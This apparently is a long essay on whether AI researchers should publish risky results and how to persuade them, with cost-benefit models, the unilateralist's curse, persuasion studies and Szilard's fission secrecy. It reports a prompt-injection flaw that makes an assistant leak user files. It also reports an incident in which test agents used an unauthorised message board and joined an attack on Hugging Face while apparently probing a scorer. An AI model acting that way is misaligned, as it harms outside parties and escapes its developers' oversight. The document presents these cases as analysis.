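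The result depends almost entirely on *k*. Using only LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4, using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and his colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

Other methods give very different rates. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used records from a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible, and found that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The contest fixes the data and the size of the model, so this figure omits gains from better data and from methods that work best on large models.

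MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the other extreme. It tracks the least computing power that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. That amount falls by a factor of 16 or 60 each year, depending on how the levels are averaged, and the post forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. These rates measure how fast others can reproduce what a leader has already done. They can take shortcuts that the leader couldn't, such as training a small model on a larger model's answers.

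In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed these estimates, including his own. His best guess was 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but he called the evidence "pretty shoddy". None of the estimates fully accounts for improvements made after a model's initial training, because companies publish too little about them.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 20% saving is worth |
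|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models and fixed data | 1.6× | 5.7 months |
| Assumption in Maria's case | 3× | 2.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 1.5 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's own guess | 10× | 1.2 months |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 0.9 months |
| MIRI, highest average | 60× | 0.7 months |

Threefold is a reasonable starting point but perhaps low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the rate between about 3 and 4, and the safety report gives 2 to 6. A higher rate would make Maria's method less important and strengthen the case for publishing. The rate is as uncertain as her two chances, since the table's highest and lowest values differ by a factor of almost nine.

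Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a similar conclusion when he modelled whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research without more computing power or human researchers. They did so in 49% of his simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

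An average rate can also hide long periods of slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of data accounts for most of the rest. In a year without such a leap, progress is slower than the average, so a 20% saving equals more months of progress.

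Maria also has to check the 20% itself. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, which adjust a model's weights during training. Researchers had often tuned the new optimizer carefully and the old one badly. After fair tuning, even the best new optimizers trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast as the old one, and the advantage shrank as models grew. But Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a speed-up of nearly 1.4 times across models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as they adjusted the settings correctly for each size.

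The largest commercial models are far bigger than any of these, so Maria can't tell from either result what a leading developer would gain. If her factor of 1.25 fell to 1.1, the 74 days would become 32 and the expected effect would be one day. Some methods improve with size, though. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold when researchers used 30 times as much computing power. Maria should test her method at several sizes to see whether the saving grows or shrinks before she puts a number into the formula.

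One study gives a little evidence on whether a leading developer would lack the method. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others, mainly on smaller models. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Developers clearly don't all have the same methods, so Maria can't assume they all know hers. But computing power explained 80–90% of performance among the most capable models, so she also can't assume that a 20% saving would matter much to developers.

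### The case as a one-page memo

A colleague who is considering whether to ask Maria for a delay could set out the case under the seven premises. On the assumptions above, the memo ends up recommending something else:

Maria is deciding whether to keep her training method private for six months, which her grant and co-authors allow. We recommend that she instead spend two weeks and a little computing time on a safety test, then publish the paper and code unless the test finds a serious problem. The risk in publishing is that a leading developer adopts the method, trains a stronger model for the same money, and reaches the power-grid threshold before grid operators have repaired their systems. The saving is equivalent to 74 days of progress. We put the chance that a leading developer lacks the method and would adopt it at 0.3, and the chance of crossing the threshold within six months at 0.1,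 so a delay would gain about two days of preparation (74 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 2.2). We see no obvious way for others to build on the method. A delay would also keep the method from two university safety groups that could train better models with it, and leave Maria's student without a paper when he applies for jobs. Maria considers a six-month delay as bad as losing three days of preparation, which is more than the delay would gain. Withholding only the code would achieve nothing, because a leading developer could rewrite it in a week. The safety test would show whether models trained this way ignore their safety training more easily, which every later user needs to know, but it is useful only before others adopt the method. A dated hash of the draft would protect Maria if a rival publishes in the meantime. If good evidence raised the chance that a leading developer lacks the method and would use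 it above 0.4, we should ask for the six-month delay.

Maria can see from the last line which facts to find out. She can also use it to check her colleague's honesty, since a persuader who can't name any such fact probably didn't base the request on the estimate. The 0.4 depends on computing power staying constant. If the developer's computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, even near certainty that it lacks the method would barely justify the delay.

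### A 90-day delay while a company fixes a flaw

Daniel studies the security of AI assistants. He has found that a few hidden words on a web page can make a popular assistant send its user's files to a stranger. The company that makes the assistant says it can fix the flaw in 90 days.

Assume that if Daniel publishes now, there is a 4% chance of serious misuse in each month before the fix. If he tells only the company, the chance is 1% a month, because criminals may find the flaw themselves. Over three months, the chance of at least one serious misuse is

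1 − 0.96³ = 11.5% if he publishes

1 − 0.99³ = 3.0% if he waits

Waiting therefore lowers the chance of serious misuse by about 8.6 percentage points. If such misuse would cost users $10 million, waiting avoids about $860,000 in expected harm. Daniel should wait if the delay would cause less than that in total losses, including losses to users who would have switched off the assistant had they known.

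He may be more confident about the cost of waiting than about the damage from an attack. If the delay would cost $100,000, he should wait if a serious misuse would cost more than about $1.2 million. He can also solve for the monthly chance of misuse without publication, assumed above to be 1%, which depends on how many criminals already know about the flaw. If the delay costs $300,000 and a misuse costs $10 million, waiting is better when that chance is below 2.9%. If someone is already selling the attack online, the chance may well be higher, and users need a warning.

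Publication could also make the company work faster. Suppose public pressure would make the company fix the flaw in 30 days instead of 90, and the fix ends the danger. The chance of misuse is then 4% if Daniel publishes and still 3% if he waits, so the break-even cost drops from $860,000 to about $100,000. If the company would fix the flaw in less than about 22 days under pressure, publishing is the safer choice even if waiting costs nothing. Before agreeing to 90 days, Daniel should find out how quickly the company has fixed other flaws, both with and without publicity.

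The calculation assumes that the fix arrives on time and reaches everyone. If only half the users have installed it by day 90, the others are still exposed when Daniel publishes. If there is no fix by then, he has to decide again, and the three months he has already waited are no reason to wait longer. His decision should depend on whether the company's new date is any more believable than the old one.

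### Leaving a project that will go on

Aisha trains AI agents to work for days without supervision. Suppose each year of her work makes a dangerous system arrive ten days sooner. If she leaves, her employer will hire someone who does 80% as much. The replacement would still bring the system eight days closer each year, so her leaving would delay it by only two days for each year she would have worked.

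Her next job may matter more. Assume that she moves to a team that finds and repairs weaknesses in AI agents, and that her work there is worth six days of extra preparation a year. If the team would otherwise have hired someone half as useful, she adds three. The total gain is then

2 days from leaving + 3 days from the new work = 5 days a year

If the burden of moving on her and her family equals the value of four days of preparation, she should go. If the safety team could have hired someone equally good, her new work adds nothing, so the gain is only two days and the same burden is a reason to stay. A persuader who spends an hour on the dangers of her present project and a minute on the new job has argued mostly about the smaller part of the gain.

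The estimate of two days could be too low or too high. If the replacement was speeding up AI just as much at a rival, and the rival leaves that post empty, the field loses eight more days of speed-up, so Aisha's departure removes all ten. But if she also delays risky releases by insisting on tests, which is worth three days a year, and her replacement wouldn't bother, her departure removes two days of harm and three days of protection. That makes the old project one day worse. She can get some evidence on both questions by asking where her employer's recent recruits came from and which releases her objections have changed.

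### When several groups have the same result

In the cases so far, each researcher has trusted her own estimate, which is risky when several groups can release the same thing. Suppose five groups have found a method that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. Each group judges honestly and independently, and has a 10% chance of mistakenly deciding to publish. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes.

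When any one of several groups can release work on its own, the most optimistic group decides for all of them, so work is released too often even if nobody is selfish or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. A similar problem affects auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the object is worth. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, though many other people could have done so earlier.

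In their model, the action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* groups sees *V* plus a random error. If *V* is negative and each group has a chance *p* of mistaking it for positive, the chance that at least one group acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm is as large as the typical error, *p* is 16%, and with four groups the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

This formula holds only if the groups' errors are independent. If all five groups rely on the same mistaken safety test, they will be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release stays at 10%. Real groups read the same papers but have different motives, so the chance is probably between 10% and 41%.

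The groups can first share their data and reasons, since some disagreements disappear once everyone knows the same facts. But when the information itself is dangerous, sharing it may be the release they want to avoid. Even describing what Maria's method saves would alert her rivals.

A group that can't talk to the others can set itself a higher bar by asking what the result is probably worth if, of all the groups that could publish, it is the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar for a case in which true values and errors both vary around zero by a typical amount of 1. A group on its own should publish whenever its estimate is above 0. The bar rises to 0.54 with two groups and to 1 with four, assuming every group uses the same bar. Maria can't measure her errors on such a scale, but she can still require a clear margin of benefit over harm.

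The groups can also agree to follow a majority vote or an institution they all accept. With five groups and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that three or more are wrong is 0.9%. If a real vote is impossible, a group can try to predict how the others would vote. Counting only the groups that can publish may bias the result, because people who thought the research too dangerous will not have pursued it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore consider giving a vote to other experts, or to everyone the decision would affect.

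The same arithmetic applies when any one group can block something good. If an agreement to hold back needs all five labs to sign, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a worthwhile agreement fails 41% of the time. If four signatures are enough, it fails 8% of the time. This is a reason to accept four, even though the fifth lab may then take advantage of the others.

Critics think people use the curse too readily to discourage independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by defying their contemporaries, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and recommends arguing from specific harms instead of a general rule of deference. Bostrom and colleagues had raised the problem themselves, noting that a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, would probably have stopped Daniel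 Ellsberg from leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independence so strongly that some excess of it was useful.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that existing institutions often catch the mistakes of optimists. A chemist who sends a doubtful drug candidate on for testing does little harm, because the tests take years. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. Publications also differ in how much stands between release and harm. A paper about a possible weakness in a model may pass through many people before anyone can exploit it, whereas trained weights are usable on the day they appear and nobody can recall them.

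The curse gives Maria a reason to correct her estimate, but it can't replace the estimate because it doesn't measure how harmful the method is. Holding back also isn't guaranteed to work. If the other four groups each have a 10% chance of publishing, there is a 34% chance that the method comes out even if she stays silent.

### Values and missing evidence

Maria assumes in all her calculations that it is better for the dangerous model to arrive later. Suppose that each year of extra preparation lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay then saves eight million lives on average, and two days save about 44,000. Suppose also that the same advanced AI would prevent 600,000 deaths a year through better medicine. About 3,300 people then die because of a two-day delay, far fewer than it saves, so delay is clearly better.

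But the 0.1 is a guess. If a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by less than 0.0075 percentage points, the medical losses exceed the lives saved, so delay does harm. Past frequencies can't show whether the true reduction is above or below that value. Better information about Maria's rivals wouldn't help either, because changing the delay from two days to 18 multiplies the lives saved and the lives lost by the same number. People who also count future generations will put the break-even value far lower, and data about AI can't determine whether to count them.

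The rule also doesn't cover every moral reason. Maria can accept every number in the memo and still refuse to publish because of concerns about consent or fairness.

People can also easily choose inputs that give the answer they want. Changing two of Maria's guesses raised the result from two days to 18, and both pairs of guesses sound reasonable. She and the colleague who wants her to wait should each write down their probability estimates before calculating anything, then compare them one at a time. If they differ only on whether leading developers already have the method, they know what to investigate. If they agree on every probability but still disagree about publishing, their dispute is about what a day's delay is worth or what Maria owes other people.

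## Making the case to a particular researcher

A written case such as the memo about Maria relies on facts that she knows better than her colleague does, including what her grant allows and how badly a delay would hurt her student, so a persuader should begin by asking questions. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, warns that established researchers have more settled views than students do, so changing their minds requires discussing with them how a new idea fits with what they already believe. Gates also suspects that, as in therapy, the relationship between the two people affects how open they are, apart from the quality of the arguments. Both points are impressions from conducting the interviews, and Gates did not measure either.

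### The conversation, step by step

Aisha, as before, trains AI agents to work for days without supervision. Her friend Tomas wants her to join the team that finds and repairs weaknesses in such agents. He can go about it in six steps, over one conversation or several:

1. Learn what Aisha is actually deciding, and by when.
2. Find out which premise of the case she rejects.
3. Answer that objection and leave the others alone.
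4. Offer something she can do with the time, money and permission she has.
5. Agree on what evidence would change her mind, and what would change his.
6. Follow up on a date they have both chosen.

Suppose Aisha's manager has only asked her to say by Friday whether she will lead the next training run. If Tomas thinks she is deciding whether to change jobs, he may make an argument about her whole career, which won't help her answer. If she has nothing to decide until next year's planning round, he can find out when that is and come back with better evidence. He should also ask who else has to agree to her decision.

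Tomas can find the premise Aisha rejects by showing her the case in writing and asking which line she finds least convincing. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on AI-risk debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If Aisha says that her agents aren't dangerous, she could be disagreeing in any of these ways. She may count only physical injury as danger, or she may never have heard of an agent breaking into anything. She may doubt that longer-running agents are more likely to do it, or think that the benefits to users justify the risk. Telling her about a break-in would help only if she hadn't heard of one.

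People also raise objections that aren't their main reason for refusing. Tomas can check by asking, "If I showed you this was wrong, would you change teams?" If Aisha says no, something else matters more, perhaps her visa or a colleague she would let down, and he should ask about that instead.

Once an advocate knows a researcher's real objection, he should focus on answering it. If she believes that her replacement would do the same work just as well, more evidence about extinction is irrelevant, but evidence about whom her employer has recently hired might help. If he has no good answer, he should admit it, and he may have to withdraw the request.

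Gates thought that researchers asked about working on alignment were really considering whether they were free to take on such a project, what they imagined the work to be, and how close it was to their own. An offer should address all three. For example, Tomas could arrange for Aisha to spend one day a week for two months with the safety team, testing agents she has trained. She would need only her manager's permission, and she would find out whether she is good at the work before giving anything up.

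Before the trial starts, Aisha and Tomas should each write down what would change their minds. Aisha might write that she will move if the team finds a serious flaw that her own group would have missed. Tomas might write that he will stop asking if the team already has an equally good applicant. His answer matters as much as hers, because if no evidence could change his mind, he would be asking her for a concession he won't make himself.

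A good mood at the end of a conversation is a poor predictor of what the researcher will do next. Gates asked some interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything, and those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs five to six months later (rank correlation 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Nobody who said no went on to report a new action at work. But of the 12 people who did report one, none had told Gates that they were interested in alignment research. That is a small group, and Gates hadn't asked everyone about their interest. Still, Tomas will learn more by asking Aisha in three months what she has done than by asking today whether she is interested.

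### Replies to the reasons researchers gave

Of the 55 interviewees who answered Gates's question about working on alignment, 35 said no. Some felt it wasn't their problem because they had other priorities, skills or positions. Some thought they would be a poor fit because they weren't at the forefront of such research. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems. Those who were interested often lacked a specific question to work on. Many researchers also assumed that governments, leading companies or society were handling the problem or would eventually.

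A researcher who says "It's not my problem" is sometimes right. A specialist in protein structures may add nothing to the danger and have no skills that would reduce it, in which case the persuader should thank her and leave. Otherwise, the reply has to show how the researcher's own work could cause harm or how her skills could help reduce the danger. Aisha's agents run for days without supervision, so Tomas can show her both. If she doubts that she is good enough, he can introduce her to someone on the team. Arkose, a nonprofit that Gates founded to draw experienced machine-learning researchers into safety work, made such introductions after its phone calls. Of 14 people who later gave feedback on an introduction, nine had spoken to the expert they were introduced to.

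Gates's report suggests telling a researcher who thinks others are handling the problem how much smaller and less well funded the safety community is than the groups building the systems. That is a start, but the size of a field doesn't show whether enough people are working on a particular problem. Tomas could ask Aisha whom she has in mind, then look up their work with her. If she names the safety team at her own company, she can ask its members which tests they never get round to.

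A researcher who has no concrete question needs one she could start on next week with tools she already has. A reading list would leave her to find the question herself, which is the hardest part. Aisha, for example, might test whether agents that are supposed to be isolated can pass messages to one another through a shared file store, and whether her company's monitoring would detect it.

In 2022 it was difficult to answer a researcher who wanted examples from current systems, but it is much easier now. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, investigated separately. Its report of 26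 August describes about 1,200 agents taking part in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This is a real case of AI systems pursuing a goal in a way their developers did not intend, at the expense of an outside company. Gates often heard another objection, that developers will test systems and fix their faults before release. This case weakens that objection because the test itself led to the harm. It is better evidence that capable systems won't do exactly what their designers want than that they will resist being shut off, since the agents appeared to be focused on the scorer. A sceptic can fairly reply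 that OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something, and that an agent built to book flights might never do anything similar.

The attack doesn't answer the other reasons researchers give for not changing their plans. A researcher who studies medical images can accept every detail and still say it isn't her problem. People can cite the incident as evidence that others are handling the problem, since OpenAI paused part of its training and outside groups investigated, or that they aren't, since OpenAI identified its own agents only after the victim had gone public. People who work on agents can find research questions in the two reports, but people in other fields may not. Even Aisha can say that these were OpenAI's agents and not hers. To connect the incident to her decision, Tomas would need to show that agents trained her way behave similarly, which she is better placed to test than he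 is.

### What tests of persuasion have measured

Persuasion can change what someone believes, what they say they would like to do, or what they do. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first two.

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 machine-learning researchers rate eight introductory essays and talks on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. The researchers preferred technical material written for people in their field. They rated an essay series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, highest. They rated Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI lowest, although people already worried about AI tend to like both. They often complained that the material was philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fear or extinction, and lacked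 empirical evidence.

Everyone received the pieces in the same order with the authors' names on them, so the authors' fame or the readers' fatigue may have affected some of the ratings. Gates and Burns ran no significance tests, and a reader calculated that the gap in liking between the top two pieces could easily be due to chance. Other readers noticed a bigger problem, which is that researchers may have liked Steinhardt's series partly because it hardly mentions existential risk and so asked them to accept less. The ratings measure opinions of the material, and researchers may like an essay without changing what they believe or do.

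In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether reading a short text changed experts' beliefs about AI risk. He randomly assigned 111 AI experts and graduate students to read one of four texts: an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, about systems that pursue the wrong goal; a vivid forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older warning about technology in general; or, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

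Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety concepts were less worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. The link is weak. Familiarity with one central concept, instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation), had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Being worried may also lead people to read more about safety. And 77% of the sample already thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most didn't need persuading of that.

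Much longer contact between people who disagreed had little more effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, debated online and held video calls over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit the debate for their changes. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited growing attention from policymakers and the public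 after GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected real demonstrations to change their views. A documented incident is therefore a better opening than another theory, although the small expected change suggests that its effect may be modest.

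The most useful result for a persuader may be one sceptic's remark that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Tomas and Aisha can disagree about the probability of extinction by a factor of 100 and still agree that she should test her agents. Tomas should look for an action that makes sense at Aisha's probability before trying to raise it to his.

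A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect, though mostly on newcomers. Nate Soares, who in 2023 had asked capabilities researchers to stop, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's counterarguments and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and afterwards. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI development continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The change looks big because people chose among wide ranges, and the mean rose by only about six points. Among 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

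The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results. Kestin and Soares measured beliefs within minutes of the event. The contrast between newcomers and experts is still plausible, and by 2022 three quarters of Gates's interviewees had already heard of AI safety. Hearing the general argument again is unlikely to change much for such people, but they may never have heard an argument about their own next decision.

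Arkose comes closest to measuring what researchers did afterwards. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and nearly everyone had only one. Arkose introduced the risks, suggested research close to the person's own field, and mentioned jobs or grants. With professors, it often discussed funds that were then open, and it stressed that leading conferences publish safety research. Of the 52% who gave feedback immediately after the call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, according to Arkose's closing announcement. If the call did nothing for those who gave no feedback, the share among all participants is 41%.

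That answer is a forecast made right after the call. In an earlier group of 86, Arkose found that 62% expected to get involved up to three months sooner, 14% expected to do so 3 to 12 months sooner, and 3.5% reported a significant change of direction. Arkose asked what people had actually done only in a form it sent after six months. Of the 12 people who had replied when Arkose reported the results, five had applied for new jobs because of the call and three had done research they otherwise would not have done. Three new projects are worth having, but people with something to report may well have been more likely to reply. Only 2.3% of the researchers Arkose contacted responded, so a friend or colleague starts with a large advantage over a stranger. Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't find funding.

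None of these projects randomly chose which researchers would hear a case about their own next decision and then compared their choices with those of the others. An organisation like Arkose could do this cheaply by taking 200 researchers who want a call, speaking to a random half now and the rest in a year, and comparing the two groups' papers, grant applications and job moves just before the second round of calls.

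### Whether to begin with extinction

Hobbhahn recommends starting with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of controlling a powerful system or of understanding how it works inside. When he began with extinction, academics were less likely to take him seriously, and some thought he wanted attention. He sympathised. He is sceptical of claims that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation, mostly because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen. Anyone who does bring up extinction should therefore explain the steps that could lead to it.

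He also advises sending papers instead of blog posts, because doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers tended to ignore blog posts but would take a paper seriously, even an unreviewed preprint. He stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some researchers worry and what they do about it. He found that this made it easier to take criticism and left the other person free to draw their own conclusions. This advice comes from one man's experience, though the complaints that Gates and Burns collected are consistent with it.

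One reader objected that many academics already thought AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars, and would go on thinking so if nobody mentioned extinction. Hobbhahn replied that he was only advising people not to start with extinction, and that many of his conversations reached it after half an hour. But in his essay he had gone further, saying that he found it easier not to mention the subject unless people asked. That differs from raising it late, because a listener who never asks won't hear the main reason for concern and so can't weigh it.

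Readers of the ratings that Gates and Burns published had a similar argument. One was alarmed at choosing arguments for how convincing they are, because the method would work just as well for false claims. Another answered that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that people whose attention is drawn to a topic are still free to reject the conclusion. That defence works only if they eventually hear the conclusion, since true statements can still mislead people about why they are being told them.

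Whether Tomas can wait to mention the risk of extinction depends on what he is asking Aisha to do. If he wants her to check whether her agents can send each other messages, ordinary security is reason enough, and she loses nothing by hearing about extinction later. If he wants her to give up a job she loves because he thinks AI may kill everyone, she needs to know that before she answers. Otherwise she can't judge whether the sacrifice is worth it, and she may feel deceived when she finds out.

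### Honesty and pressure

Tomas should describe the evidence accurately, including the parts that weaken his case. If he tells Aisha that 700 agents tried to escape human control, she can read METR's report, see that their apparent aim was to understand a scoring program, and reasonably doubt everything else he has told her. If he estimates her effect on the danger at two days a year, he shouldn't say that her work is bringing about the end of the world.

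He should also tell her what he stands to gain, for example if he is recruiting for the safety team or a funder is paying him for each researcher he brings in. Hiding coordination would be just as bad. If he quietly asks four mutual friends to raise the subject with her, she will take their remarks as four independent opinions when they are repeating his.

The risk of pressure is greatest when the person making the case has power over the researcher. A doctoral student can't easily refuse a supervisor who writes her references, and a grant applicant can't easily argue with a funder. A supervisor who wants a student to withhold a paper can explain the reasons, promise in writing that refusing won't affect funding or references, and suggest that the student talk to someone outside the lab before answering. The student may still not believe the promise, so it is often better for someone else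 to make the case. The supervisor can still openly decide which projects the lab will pay for. Presenting an order as a free choice is worse, because the student has to give up the work and also appears to have volunteered to do so.

Persuaders can put pressure on themselves too. If Tomas counts a conversation as a failure whenever Aisha doesn't change teams, he will be tempted to push harder or accept a token change.

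### Changes in name only

The most common token change is probably relabeling the same research as safety work. Hobbhahn admits he once did this. He thinks people seldom mean to fool themselves, and that it is best to point out the pattern kindly.

Aisha could fall into it without noticing. She might rename her project "reliable long-running agents", add a paragraph on safety to her next paper and give a talk at a safety workshop, while 95% of her computing time still goes to making agents work for longer. Reliability is a real safety goal, but it also makes agents more useful, so the new name wouldn't show whether her work had changed. To check, she and Tomas can compare her list of experiments and computing budget from before their first conversation with those from six months later.

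A promised delay can also achieve nothing, as when a researcher agrees to hold back a paper until March but her experiments were never going to finish before April. The persuader can check for this by asking for her planned submission date before he makes the request. If she withholds the paper but describes the method in a job talk, people in the audience may still be able to reproduce it.

Sometimes a refusal is a better result than any of these. Aisha might spend her two months with the safety team, find that it has several better applicants, and return to her old job with a test for hidden messages that her group then uses before every long training run. Tomas would not have got what he asked for, but by the standard he wrote down beforehand, he should stop asking.

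## Attempts to stop publication: nuclear fission and GPT-2

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade rival laboratories in several countries to stop publishing on nuclear fission. He failed that spring, but by the summer of 1940 American physicists were voluntarily withholding their important fission results. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, and students who had built their own versions had to decide whether to release them. In both cases people were arguing about particular results that were ready to publish, and many of them left a record of their reasons, though two cases can't show how often such requests succeed.

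### Szilard's attempt in 1939

In December 1938 researchers discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what he did about it from the physicists' letters and later interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and because he had patented it, they suspected he wanted money.

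When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he was unemployed and living in New York. He wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means people may die. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. AI researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% disagree in much the same way about what to do.

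Szilard expected Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris to look for the neutrons too, so he wrote to Joliot on 2 February. He warned in general terms that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said that perhaps nobody should publish on the subject. But he did not ask Joliot to decide anything. He wrote that the physicists in New York had not reached a conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did.

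Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot as well. He said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy. His letter made secrecy look like Szilard's private idea and suggested that Columbia would publish first if Paris waited. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had given up. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

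The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, and a long discussion didn't change his disagreement with Szilard about the danger. But he considered it fair to let the majority decide, so he accepted its decision and arranged for the journal to delay the papers.

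The agreement weakened as soon as they heard about the French paper. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought that Joliot would have to join them eventually, because otherwise Columbia would know his results but he wouldn't know Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, a respected physicist and the group's administrative head.

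While Pegram considered it, Szilard finally sent his cable, which he had written with Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Halban. Weisskopf signed it. They asked whether Joliot would delay publication as the Columbia physicists had done. Researchers would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. This request was much better than the February letter because it specified an action, protected priority and let the participants keep reading each other's work.

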